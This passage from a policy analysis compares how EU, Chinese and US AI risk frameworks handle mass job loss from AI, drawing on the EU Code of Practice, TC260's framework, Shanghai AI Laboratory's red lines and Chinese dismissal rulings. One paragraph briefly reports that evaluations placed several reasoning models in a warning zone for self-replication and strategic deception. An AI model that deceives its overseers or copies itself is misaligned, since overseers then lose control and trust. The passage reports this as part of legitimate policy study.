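The same approach could separate a model's skill at bookkeeping from the number of bookkeepers it displaces. The developer would measure the skill, then monitor how many businesses used the model for bookkeeping, how quickly that number grew, and whether displaced workers found comparable jobs. If the results were bad, any response could apply only to bookkeeping. However, the developer would have less incentive to act than it does with false statements, because it wants to remove those as defects, while customers pay for good bookkeeping.

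The Berkeley proposal's final threshold for misinformation also covers less harm than its analysis describes. It applies to outputs that cause "immediate severe harms", which faster spread could make worse, and the example given is false information about vaccines during a pandemic. A slow loss of trust in the news would not obviously qualify, although the paper describes that loss at length and it was a main reason for studying the subject. The researchers set out to include cumulative harm, but they limited this threshold to immediate harm.

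The Berkeley proposal is more convincing on how people come to tolerate more harm over time. It raises the question of whether it is already too late to set a limit on misinformation, since people have become used to levels they might have rejected ten years earlier. The same could happen with unemployment. If long-term unemployment rose from 2% to 6% over a decade, 6% might come to seem normal, and a limit written at the end of the decade would probably be looser than one written at the start.

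### How the authors divide responsibility

Raman and colleagues hold the developer, rather than the businesses that deploy the model, responsible for estimating the risk of a single catastrophe such as a biological attack, however difficult that is. For harms that build up across society, they want researchers and civil society to assess how severe the harm could be, governments to decide how much of it society will accept, and developers to keep their models within that level.

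Governments have this role because a company may accept a very different level of risk from the public. The paper cites a survey of AI experts in which between 51% and 78% agreed that third parties should set such thresholds. Almost 97% considered it technically feasible to halt development or deployment as soon as a model breached one. This ability is of little help with job loss, because switching off a model does not restore jobs that have already been cut.

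Newman and colleagues compare AI with food and medicines, where manufacturers do not have the final say on safety. They want independent bodies to help set the thresholds as well as check compliance. They do not count industry associations as independent, because the leading developers provide nearly all of the associations' funding. Their most direct recommendation is that a company's plan for a model approaching an intolerable risk must include refusing to release it. But their evidence of urgency comes from cyberattacks, weapons and models that behave badly in tests. They do not indicate that any model was close to the threshold for job loss, which would be hard to show because that threshold has no number.

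Under this arrangement, the developer has to make a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough. For weapons, it can present test results and describe its safeguards, but for jobs it would have to show that no large group would be left destitute, which means predicting the decisions of employers and legislatures in every country where the model is sold. The arrangement could work for employment if regulators first turned that social outcome into requirements for things a developer can reasonably answer for, such as its prices, the speed of its release and the uses it permits. The paper does not explain how regulators would do this.

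The three-way division also leaves out employers, although they decide who loses a job. The authors expect deployers to keep much of the practical responsibility anyway. They hope market pressure will lead developers to supply tests that deployers can adapt to their own fields.

### Later work, objections and adoption

The group's next paper on thresholds, from largely the same team in January 2026, covers cyberattacks and does not develop the threshold for job loss. In it, Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative and criticise companies for using undefined words such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant". The criticism applies equally to "substantial", "adequate" and "large" in the group's own threshold for job loss.

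Their proposed solution is the Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect the causes of an outcome and each link has a probability. Analysts can combine test results, historical data and expert opinion in it, and update the probabilities when new evidence arrives. They demonstrate it on phishing, but it would suit the two invented countries too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that employers adopt the model widely, and a 40% chance that wide adoption leaves 300,000 people in long-term unemployment. If that happens, the chance that income support fails is 5% in country A and 50% in country B. Ignoring other routes to the same outcome, the probability of mass destitution is

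country A: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 1%

country B: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10%.

If a survey of firms then raised the estimated chance of wide adoption to 80%, the results would rise to 1.6% and 16%. A government that tolerated a 5% risk would find the first acceptable and the second too high. It could also see that better income support would reduce the risk in country B more than a slightly less capable model would. However, most of the inputs would be guesses, and multiplying them can make the answer look more precise than it is.

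*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about red lines for automated AI research, in which even supporters of red lines saw a "specification problem", meaning that a more exact threshold drifts further from the danger it is supposed to capture. One former researcher at a frontier laboratory described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A threshold for job loss could have the same specification problem. For example, a limit of 500,000 dismissals would miss every vacancy that an employer left unfilled.

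There is also a case against setting such a threshold at all. *Astra* (2026), a framework for assessing the safety of AI systems, excludes labour market disruption from its scope. It describes this and similar societal risks as ill-defined, systemic and impossible to solve through technical work alone, though it counts them among the most existential threats from AI. The Berkeley threshold is indeed ill-defined as it stands. *Astra* is also right that technical work alone is not enough, but that is an argument against giving the whole task to engineers, which Raman and colleagues do not propose.

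No company or government appears to have adopted the job-loss threshold, though the general idea of setting risk limits has spread much further. For example, the same Berkeley centre's *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) asks organisations to set their own thresholds for unacceptable risk. But in September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* still described existing definitions of intolerable risk as largely qualitative, based on capabilities, or both.

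## The European Union: systemic risk for developers, notice to workers for employers

The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", a term defined broadly enough to include mass job loss. But neither the Act nor the code of practice that explains how to comply with it mentions employment in connection with these risks, so each developer initially decides whether job loss counts. Employers have a separate duty to inform workers before using certain AI systems on them, but this duty does not limit dismissals.

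### Whether the definition covers job loss

Under Article 3(65) of the Act, a systemic risk must meet all of these conditions:

- It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because they harm, or could foreseeably harm, people's health, safety or fundamental rights, public security, or "the society as a whole".
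- It can spread at scale along the value chain, for example from the developer to software companies and on to their customers.

*Article 3* also defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A large effect on the market therefore counts as a risk only if it could harm someone.

The Act's recitals help courts interpret it but impose no duties of their own. Under *Recital 110*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, systemic risks "include, but are not limited to" major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and negative effects on democratic processes and on "public and economic security". Another recital, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act, includes "societal or economic harm" among the harms that AI can cause.

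None of these passages settles whether job loss counts as a systemic risk. The argument for including it is that if several million people lost their livelihoods within a few years, most people would call that a negative effect on society as a whole. The definition also does not require an attacker or a sudden event, and economic harm is a recognised kind of harm.

The phrase "economic security" gives this reading less support than it seems to. In EU policy it usually means protection from threats such as fragile supply chains, leaks of sensitive technology and economic pressure from foreign governments, though it could also mean that households have a secure income. The recital places it beside "public security", which suggests the policy meaning. A developer could reasonably count a foreign takeover of the EU's payment systems as a threat to economic security without counting the dismissal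 of 2.5 million office workers as one.

The requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities is a harder obstacle. If an older, cheaper model can already do the same work, the job loss is arguably not specific to the most advanced models. Much displacement may be of this kind, since employers often need years to reorganise around a technology that already works. The requirement is easier to meet for jobs that only the newest models can do.

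On the better reading, the definition can include mass job loss caused by the newest models, but no wording requires a developer to read it that way.

### How a developer identifies a systemic risk

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to comply with the Act. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the chapter, and the Commission released the final text on 10 July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. Following it helps developers demonstrate compliance but is not conclusive evidence, and developers that don't sign must show that they comply by other means.

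Every signatory must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

OpenAI covers the same four in the document it wrote partly to comply with the Code.

Signatories must look for further systemic risks. An appendix gives five types to consider, in the Act's wording: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then lists examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile their own list. The examples include economic security, concentration of power, discrimination, privacy, the environment and the welfare of animals and other non-humans, but not jobs, wages or inequality. A developer therefore has to consider whether its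 model could concentrate power, but could compile its list without mentioning unemployment.

The developer begins the search by listing risks that might be systemic, using research, data on similar models and reports of past incidents. It must also consider relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, and from the Office's scientific panel. The AI Office could therefore make every signatory consider employment by publishing a warning about it, although the signatories would not have to agree with the warning.

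Next, the developer analyses the nature of each risk on the list. The "essential" characteristics are the conditions in the Act's definition. Samwald and colleagues add six "contributing" characteristics: the risk grows with the model's capabilities, grows with the model's reach, can materialise rapidly, can set off other risks, is hard or impossible to reverse, or allows a few people or events to do disproportionate damage. The developer takes these into account, but a risk need not have all six.

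Under the Code, slow onset counts against treating job loss as systemic but does not decide the matter, whereas OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks can exclude a harm because it is gradual and repairable. The developer also considers what might increase the risk, such as how many businesses use the model, how autonomously it works, and how vulnerable the affected social environment is, all of which are relevant to employment. The developer then decides which of the listed risks are systemic.

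### Tiers, safety margins and unacceptable risks

The Code leaves each signatory to set and justify its own criteria for how much of each risk is acceptable. For most risks, the criteria are tiers of risk defined by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The signatory also describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when one of its models will reach the next tier.

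If tiers do not suit a risk outside the mandatory four, the signatory may use other criteria. This option could help with job loss, because a limit could be based on the number of people out of work instead of the model's test score. The signatory must then estimate the probability and severity of the harm, either in words, such as "moderate", or in numbers. One suggested format combines a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros.

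Developers must include a safety margin when they compare the estimate with the limit, to allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that underestimate what it can do, and safeguards that fail. Under the precautionary principle in Recital (g) of the Code, developers should also consider where current rates of adoption would lead when scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment.

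A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the signatory must reduce them to an acceptable level before going ahead. To do this, it withholds the model, restricts its use, or withdraws or recalls it, as necessary; adds safeguards; and repeats the assessment.

### A model that could replace most customer-service work

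In an invented case, a developer is preparing to release a new model in the EU, where one million people work in customer service. The developer finds that the model can resolve 80% of the requests these workers now handle, up from 45% for its previous model.

The developer must consider economic security when it lists possible systemic risks, so it adds the loss of customer-service jobs. It then checks this risk against the essential characteristics. The rise from 45% to 80% suggests that the risk is specific to the newest capabilities. The opposite conclusion would be easier to defend if a rival's older model could already resolve 75% with good software around it. The effect on the market could clearly be significant. It could also spread along the value chain, because a few makers of call-centre software might build the model into their products and sell them to thousands of employers.

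The contributing characteristics are mixed. The risk grows with the model's capability and reach, and decisions by a few software makers could affect many workers. Most of the job losses would probably take years, but a company can end a contract with an outside call centre much sooner. Some, but not all, of the workers would find comparable jobs. The developer could defend either classification on this evidence.

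Suppose the developer decides that the risk is systemic. It writes scenarios, tests the model further and studies how employers are likely to respond. Samwald and colleagues suggest research methods that would suit this subject, including market analyses, forecasts, surveys and interviews with members of the public. The developer then sets a limit of 150,000 on the number of displaced workers who still lack a comparable job after two years.

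To estimate the outcome, it assumes that the employers of 40% of customer-service staff adopt the model, that these employers cut half of the jobs, and that 60% of the displaced workers still lack comparable work after two years:

1,000,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 120,000.

This is within the limit. But adoption is hard to predict, and at 60% adoption the result would be 180,000. A developer that allows for this uncertainty in its safety margin would have to judge the risk unacceptable, even though its central estimate is within the limit.

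The developer could respond by limiting access for the first two years to employers who together employ 40% of the staff. The Code lists gradually expanding access, guided by monitoring, as a possible safeguard, though this would not stop employers from buying a rival's model. Most of the Code's other examples, such as filtering training data or teaching a model to refuse requests, would not help here.

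Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report that justifies its decision and describes foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. In this case, the limit of 150,000 corresponds to adoption of 50%:

1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 150,000.

The developer could therefore report that it would have to reconsider if adoption approached half.

If the developer instead decides that the risk is not systemic, far less follows:

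| Duty under the Code | If job loss is classed as systemic | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Describe in the Model Report how it searched for further risks | Yes | Yes |
| Write scenarios and estimate probability and severity | Yes | No |
| Set tiers or another limit, with a safety margin | Yes | No |
| Hold back or restrict the model if job loss exceeds the limit | Yes | No |
| Monitor job loss after release | Yes | No |
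| Assess the four mandatory risks | Yes | Yes |

The duty to describe the search has some value because the AI Office can see whether the developer considered economic security and can question its reasoning. The public may see much less of that description.

The developer's incentives also favour the second outcome, because classifying the job losses as a systemic risk would bring new costs and might restrict sales. Even a developer that accepts the classification can choose a high limit. If this developer had set its limit at 500,000 displaced workers, it would still have had to justify the figure, but it would not have had to do anything about adoption.

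### How the list changed between the drafts

The drafters shortened the list of mandatory risks from six to five and then to four. The first draft, which the law firm Latham & Watkins dates to 14 November 2024, listed cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination.

Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) argued that this list was too narrow and relied too heavily on categories that a few large developers had chosen for their own frameworks. Hugging Face was more worried about unintentional harm from businesses that use immature AI at great scale. One of its examples was a system marketed as able to summarise a person's history well enough to assign unemployment benefits. That is a risk to people who have lost their jobs, but Hugging Face did not raise job loss itself.

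The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) reduced the mandatory list to five by treating automated AI research as part of the loss of human oversight. It put economic effects on a further list that signatories had to consider, which included any other risk with large-scale negative effects on "economic stability". That phrase fits a sudden rise in unemployment better than "economic security" does.

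The second draft also explained how the drafters had chosen the mandatory risks. Major international documents had to recognise each risk, someone had to have shown that parts of it could be assessed, and a developer had to be able to assess it meaningfully. The drafters accepted that a developer might be able to assess some risks but not reduce them. Job loss could be one of these, since a developer can study which tasks its customers automate but cannot control whom they dismiss.

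Two other provisions of the second draft would have suited job loss. One let developers define tiers by expected harm, or by the scale and type of use, as well as by capability. The other required them, where possible, to put their tiers on a scale that allowed comparison between companies. The final rules on acceptance criteria contain no such provision for comparison, so one developer could set a limit of 50,000 lost jobs and another a limit of 500,000, and neither would have to explain the difference.

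The third draft, of March 2025, made only four risks mandatory: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It moved discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights to a list for "potential consideration". The drafters justified this by saying that these risks are "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as those on data protection and online platforms. The Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties organisation, quotes this justification in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025).

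CDT's European office and other groups, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the European Writers' Council, objected in a joint letter to the Commission, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They complained that developers would no longer have to investigate which risks their models posed and could select risks from an optional list instead. Outside assessors would then examine only the selected risks.

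The letter's signatories responded to three arguments for the change. One was that compliance would be easier if the Code resembled the safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories replied that all but one of the company frameworks cited in the draft's explanatory notes failed to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material. The exchange is also relevant to job loss because it shows how the narrow scope of voluntary company policies can carry over into the rules for complying with a law.

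Another argument was that such harms arise mostly when a business builds a model into a product, so that business should deal with them. The same argument could be made even more strongly about job loss. The groups replied in their letter that the Act requires developers to assess every systemic risk, whatever duties other companies have. They also rejected the idea that systemic risks must emerge from high-impact capabilities alone, pointing out that the Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk because of an equivalent impact. But the Act's definition of systemic risk contains the word "specific", so this reply is weaker than the other two.

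Hugging Face wanted to change the third draft in the opposite direction. In its *EU AI Act* post of March 2025, it argued that only cyberattacks were concrete enough to be mandatory. It suggested moving the other three risks to the optional list, because small developers could not prove they had managed a danger that scientists had not agreed how to measure. The same objection would apply to adding job loss to the mandatory list, since economists can measure unemployment but have no agreed method of attributing it to one model.

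The final version keeps the four mandatory risks but requires the wider search again. Developers must draw on examples that include discrimination and privacy. This is roughly what the civil society groups had asked for, although they had wanted these risks to have a stronger status. "Economic stability" has become "economic security", and concentration of power, which was not among the second draft's listed risks, is now an example. The published objections from CDT and Hugging Face do not account for either change. Neither group mentioned jobs in them, so employment seems to be missing from the Code at least partly because the most prominent critics focused on other issues.

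### What employers must tell workers

The Act gives employers duties as deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system in their own work. Under Article 26(7), an employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before it uses a "high-risk" AI system at the workplace. In employment, high-risk systems are mainly those that help recruit people, decide on promotions or dismissals, allocate tasks according to someone's behaviour or personality, or monitor and evaluate performance.

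This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for employment systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The exact boundary of the high-risk category is still being worked out. The Commission published draft guidelines on it on 19 May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

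Suppose a telephone company employs 2,000 customer-service workers and buys two products based on the new model. One monitors calls, scores each worker and recommends whom to dismiss. This is a high-risk system, so from December 2027 the company will have to inform the workers before using it. The other product answers customers directly, and the company closes the department because the product can replace all 2,000 workers. That product makes no decisions about the workers, so it is probably not high-risk, in which case Article 26(7) would not require the company to tell them anything.

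Even where the duty applies, the employer only has to give notice. Article 26(7) does not require the workers' consent, limit the number of dismissals, or oblige the employer to offer retraining or other work. Notice can still help. Workers who know that software scores their calls can challenge a mistaken score, and a union can raise the subject in negotiations. Notice also comes before the system is in use, when an employer is most likely to change its plans.

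Other laws fill part of the gap. An EU directive on collective redundancies requires employers to consult workers' representatives before large rounds of dismissals, whatever the cause, and to discuss ways of avoiding or reducing them. It would apply if the telephone company dismissed all 2,000 workers together, but probably not if the company stopped replacing people who left. The AI Act also allows member states to adopt rules that protect workers better when employers use AI, so a national parliament could require employers to give notice of replacement as well as monitoring.

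### The Commission's powers over developers

National authorities will supervise employers, but the Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models. It has had the power to enforce their duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask a developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have the model withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

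The Commission does not appear to have used these powers over job loss or any other economic risk, though it has had them only briefly. Its regular contact with the signatories has focused on other subjects. CADE, a project that follows digital policy for civil society groups, summarises the third meeting of the Commission's taskforce of signatories in *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. The participants discussed how to forecast when models will reach more dangerous levels of capability, and whether to combine the companies' estimates into an industry-wide forecast. They could forecast the automation of particular occupations in the same way. A combined forecast would be more useful there than one company's figures because employers can switch between models.

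The Commission would have to show a serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk before it could order a developer to reduce job losses. It would then face the disputes about "society as a whole" and "specific" capabilities, probably in court, against a company with a lot of revenue at stake. It would have a much easier case against a developer that had classed job loss as systemic, set a limit of 150,000 workers and then ignored it. A cautious legal department might therefore advise against classing job loss as systemic. The AI Office could weaken that incentive by issuing guidance on when displacement counts as a systemic risk, so that a developer could not avoid the duty just by leaving employment off its list.

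## China: a national governance framework and a laboratory's risk framework

China's national AI safety framework lists disruption of employment as a risk but sets no limit on it. The EU's code of practice, by contrast, leaves developers to decide whether to include job loss among the risks they list. A Shanghai laboratory's separate framework sets limits, which it calls red lines, but none concerns jobs. Chinese workers replaced by AI get more protection from ordinary labour law, under which arbitrators and courts have ruled against employers.

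### From views on employment to demand for labour

The national framework comes from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) mentioned employment only in passing, among the ethical risks. TC260 warned that AI might overturn traditional views on employment, childbearing and education, and so unsettle the social order. This concern was more about attitudes and stability than about people losing work. The technical measures for ethical risks were checks on data and outputs to prevent discrimination, and emergency controls for AI in key sectors, neither of which would help workers whose jobs had been automated.

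TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists labour-market effects and the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among its significant additions. Version 1.0 had two classes of risk, one for flaws in the technology and one for dangers in its use. Version 2.0 added a third class, "derivative" risks, which result from large-scale adoption of AI. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European project that follows Chinese standards, this class includes job replacement, pressure on energy and other resources, and threats to education and innovation. Gradual job loss fits this class because derivative risks can arise without an attacker or a malfunction.

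The new wording also describes an economic mechanism. People's Daily Online's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* quotes the passage in English: as capital, technology and data become more important, "the value of labor is weakened" and demand for traditional labour falls markedly. This describes ordinary, lawful automation, although the article introduces it as a result of AI "misuse". The passage covers falling wages as well as dismissals. It gives no figure, so a fall of either 5% or 50% in demand for bookkeepers could count as marked.

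TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published a year later, keeps the three classes. It describes derivative risks as effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, and possibly the loss of human control. Much of the new material concerns AI agents and robots. The principles include a commitment to timely action against risks to the public's rights and interests, but they also make promoting AI innovation the first priority. They could therefore support either a regulator who wanted to slow the automation of office work or a software company that opposed the regulator.

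### What the risk grades measure

Version 2.0 introduced five grades of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Assessors consider the setting in which people use the AI, how intelligent it is, and how widely people use it. Version 3.0 retains these factors. Grading is meant to match the strictness of the safeguards to the risk.

None of the three factors measures job losses. The setting matters because an error does more harm in a hospital than in a game, but that has little to do with how many people the hospital employs. Intelligence is also a poor guide to displacement, because a cheap, simple program that reads invoices may replace more clerks than an advanced model that few firms can afford. Scale comes closest, because a bookkeeping system used in 100,000 firms can displace more people than the same system used in ten. But wide use may also mean that the system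 is helping many bookkeepers do their work instead of replacing them.

The grading also seems to apply to one use of AI at a time. SESEC reports that TC260 has invited experts to help develop a national standard for classifying and grading AI applications. If so, an assessor could grade each of 20 bookkeeping products as moderate because it displaces 20,000 people, and overlook the total of 400,000. The Frontier Model Forum describes this problem as "risk creep".

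Even an "extremely serious" grade would call for stricter precautions with a particular system but set no limit on unemployment. TC260 could add expected job losses as a fourth factor, so that developers or users would at least have to estimate them. It would still need a separate rule for total job losses across systems.

### Red lines at Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes it as an example for developers of general-purpose models to adopt. The framework is much closer to OpenAI's or Anthropic's than to TC260's because it specifies what should happen when a model becomes too dangerous.

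The central idea is a pair of thresholds. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and a yellow line gives early warning that a model is approaching it. The lines divide models into three zones:

- In the green zone, developers may deploy a model with routine precautions and continue to monitor it.
- In the yellow zone, they strengthen the safeguards and control deployment more tightly.
- In the red zone, they suspend development, deployment or both.

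One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Evaluators assess how close a model is to this line with tests such as WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks. A high score can justify a closer look, though it does not prove that anyone could make a pathogen.

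The laboratory applied the method in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The report covers seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Several reasoning models were in the yellow zone for self-replication or deception. Employment is not one of the seven areas, so the report does not place any model in a zone for its effects on the labour market.

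Part of the laboratory's method would apply to job displacement. The laboratory analyses the environment in which a model operates, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible. For bookkeeping, the environment would be the accounts departments that might buy the model, and the capability would be reconciling accounts without help. The source of the threat is harder to identify, because the employer is not misusing the model. The same problem arises with the industry commitments that *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* quotes, which call for signatories to assess the "abuse" of AI systems.

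A yellow line could nevertheless suit a gradual harm. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), the paper that set out the idea, proposes only basic testing for models below the line and more rigorous checks above it. A yellow line for job displacement could prompt an investigation while most of the affected people were still at work, and before anyone had settled how much displacement is intolerable. But according to the paper, such lines require a scientific consensus on the risks and on where the boundaries belong. That consensus does not yet exist for job displacement.

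The framework has since influenced at least one Chinese developer. In November 2026, employees of Concordia AI and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI) published a version for models whose weights anyone can download, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It appeared two and a half years after the summit at which Z.AI signed the Seoul commitments.

### What the government asks of employers

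The Chinese government wants employers to adopt AI quickly, but it also wants to limit the damage to employment. In August 2025 the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" opinions, which promote AI in virtually every industry until 2035. The opinions also call for assessing the risk to employment and directing resources towards innovations likely to create jobs. In July 2026 four ministries proposed a system for assessing AI's effect on employment, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地擬五年內分三階段推進「人工智能+人社」應用發展* (2026).

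More detailed guidelines followed on 23 October 2026. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) summarises their 18 tasks, which range from creating new AI occupations to early warning of job losses. The most novel proposal for employers is an "unemployment buffer period". A firm that introduces AI on a large scale would tell affected workers in advance and help them retrain, move to another post or find work elsewhere.

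The government "encourages" (鼓励) firms to explore a buffer-period system, according to the Chinese wording in IT之家's *国务院办公厅：积极增强人工智能创造就业机会等正面效应，有效减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响*. Some news reports present the buffer period as a requirement, but a telephone company that replaced 2,000 customer-service workers could ignore the suggestion without breaking the guidelines. The suggestion does cover those workers, though, whereas the EU AI Act's duty to give notice probably does not.

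The guidelines go further for some projects. Rai (2026) reports in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* that they call for an employment-risk assessment when a project could significantly affect jobs and the sector has market-access requirements, which are conditions a business must meet before operating there. This could give officials some leverage, since they already decide who may enter the sector. But Rai describes coordinated support for displaced workers as the follow-up, and doesn't mention refusing a project because it would eliminate too many jobs.

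Officials are also supposed to consider the scale, intensity and pace of AI adoption in labour-intensive industries, and to prioritise its use in dangerous work and occupations short of staff. A robot that inspects a mine would come before one that replaces garment workers. This is one of the few policies in any country that treats the speed of deployment as something to manage to protect employment.

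Two economists interviewed in 联合早报's *中国加强AI就业替代风险预警* support the concern about speed. Chen Bo of the National University of Singapore says technology can replace workers at once, while the industries that might employ them take time to appear. Since nobody can predict those industries, he thinks the practical course is to slow the replacement. Xu Tianchen of the Economist Intelligence Unit says that if every firm uses AI to cut costs, total demand may fall and hurt all of them. He does not rule out future official guidance on layoffs. But slower adoption would also delay productivity gains.

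### Dismissals before arbitrators and courts

China's Labour Contract Law already limits dismissals. Article 40 allows an employer to dismiss someone with 30 days' notice, or an extra month's pay, if a major change in "objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. Some employers have argued that replacing a job with AI is such a change.

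Beijing's labour authorities published a case of this kind in December 2025. A man surnamed Liu had collected map data by hand for a technology company since 2009. In 2024 the company switched to automated collection using AI, closed his department and dismissed him under Article 40. An arbitration commission ruled the dismissal unlawful, and the courts agreed at first instance and on appeal. They reasoned that the clause is meant for events outside the employer's control, such as a natural disaster or a relocation forced by a policy change. They held that the company had chosen to adopt AI to compete, and that by dismissing Liu it had passed the ordinary risk of technological change on to him.

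The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court published a similar decision in April 2026. A man surnamed Zhou earned 25,000 yuan a month for checking the quality of an AI system's answers. His employer said AI could now do the work, offered him another post at 15,000 yuan, and dismissed him when he refused. The court held that replacing him with AI did not make the contract impossible to perform, and it did not regard a post with a 40% pay cut as a reasonable alternative.

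These rulings make replacement more expensive, but they don't prevent it. An unlawfully dismissed worker can ask for the job back or for compensation, which is twice the normal severance of about one month's pay per year of service. Someone who had worked for ten years at 10,000 yuan a month would normally receive

10 × 10,000 = 100,000 yuan,

and 200,000 yuan if the dismissal was unlawful. If the AI costs 20,000 yuan a year and saves the annual salary of 120,000 yuan, the employer recovers the extra 100,000 yuan within a year. A large firm might well accept that cost.

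Article 41 of the law also lets an employer dismiss at least 20 people, or 10% of its staff, because of "major technological innovation" if it still needs to reduce its workforce after changing people's contracts. The employer must explain the situation to the union or all the staff 30 days beforehand, hear their views and report its plan to the labour authorities. Liu's and Zhou's cases both concerned Article 40, so they don't rule out dismissals under Article 41. Neither case helps people whose fixed-term contracts expire, freelancers who lose their clients, or graduates who apply for jobs that no longer exist. Other courts can use published decisions of this kind as guidance but don't have to follow them.

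### Which texts bind anyone

The Chinese texts differ greatly in their legal force, and the one that describes the risk most fully has almost none:

| Text | Limit on job loss | Whom it binds | Institution responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework | No overall limit | Nobody directly | TC260, guided by the cyberspace regulator |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework | No red line for jobs | Only developers that choose to adopt it | The developer itself |
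| Guidelines of October 2026 on AI and employment | No overall limit | Local governments and departments; employers mostly receive encouragement | Labour and planning departments |
| Employment plan for 2026–30 | No "large-scale unemployment" | Government bodies | State Council |
| Labour Contract Law | Conditions for each dismissal, but no overall limit | Employers | Arbitration commissions and courts |

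TC260's framework could gain force over time. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* describes a path from the framework to national standards, then to rules for particular industries, and then to how companies grade their own systems. A standard for grading AI applications could therefore affect what a bank or hospital does, even though the framework is voluntary. It would affect employment only if its drafters included job loss in the assessment.

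The closest thing to a national risk tolerance is in the employment plan, *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (2026), in which the State Council makes avoiding the risk of large-scale unemployment its "bottom line" for 2026–30. The October guidelines bring AI-related job risks under the existing mechanism for preventing mass unemployment and call for contingency plans, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI搶飯碗！陸開發AI新職缺 管控失業*.

An advantage of this kind of limit over a threshold for AI models is that the government can respond to rising unemployment without first proving which model, or even which technology, caused it. But the limit is vague. China's urban labour force is roughly 500 million people, so if 2.5 million office workers lost their jobs and found no others, unemployment would rise by half a percentage point, from 5.2% (the rate in September 2026) to 5.7%. The phrase "large-scale unemployment" does not make clear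 whether a rise of that size would count.

The overall rate can also hide harm to particular groups. Unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 who were not students was already 18% in September, and they would be among the first to suffer if firms stopped hiring beginners. Someone who loses an office job and delivers meals for half the pay still counts as employed. The national limit would therefore fail to capture some of the weakening in the "value of labor" that TC260 warned about, unless the government also tracked wages and the kinds of work people did.

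## The United States: catastrophe laws, a voluntary NIST framework and employment rules

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make the largest AI developers publish frontier AI risk frameworks, but all three laws define risk in ways that exclude job loss. The federal government's AI Risk Management Framework is broad enough to include job loss, but it is voluntary, and each organisation that uses it decides how much risk to accept. Rules for employers deal with dismissals more directly, but they collect information or regulate how a firm makes decisions, and do not limit how many people it may replace with AI.

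### One definition of catastrophe in three states

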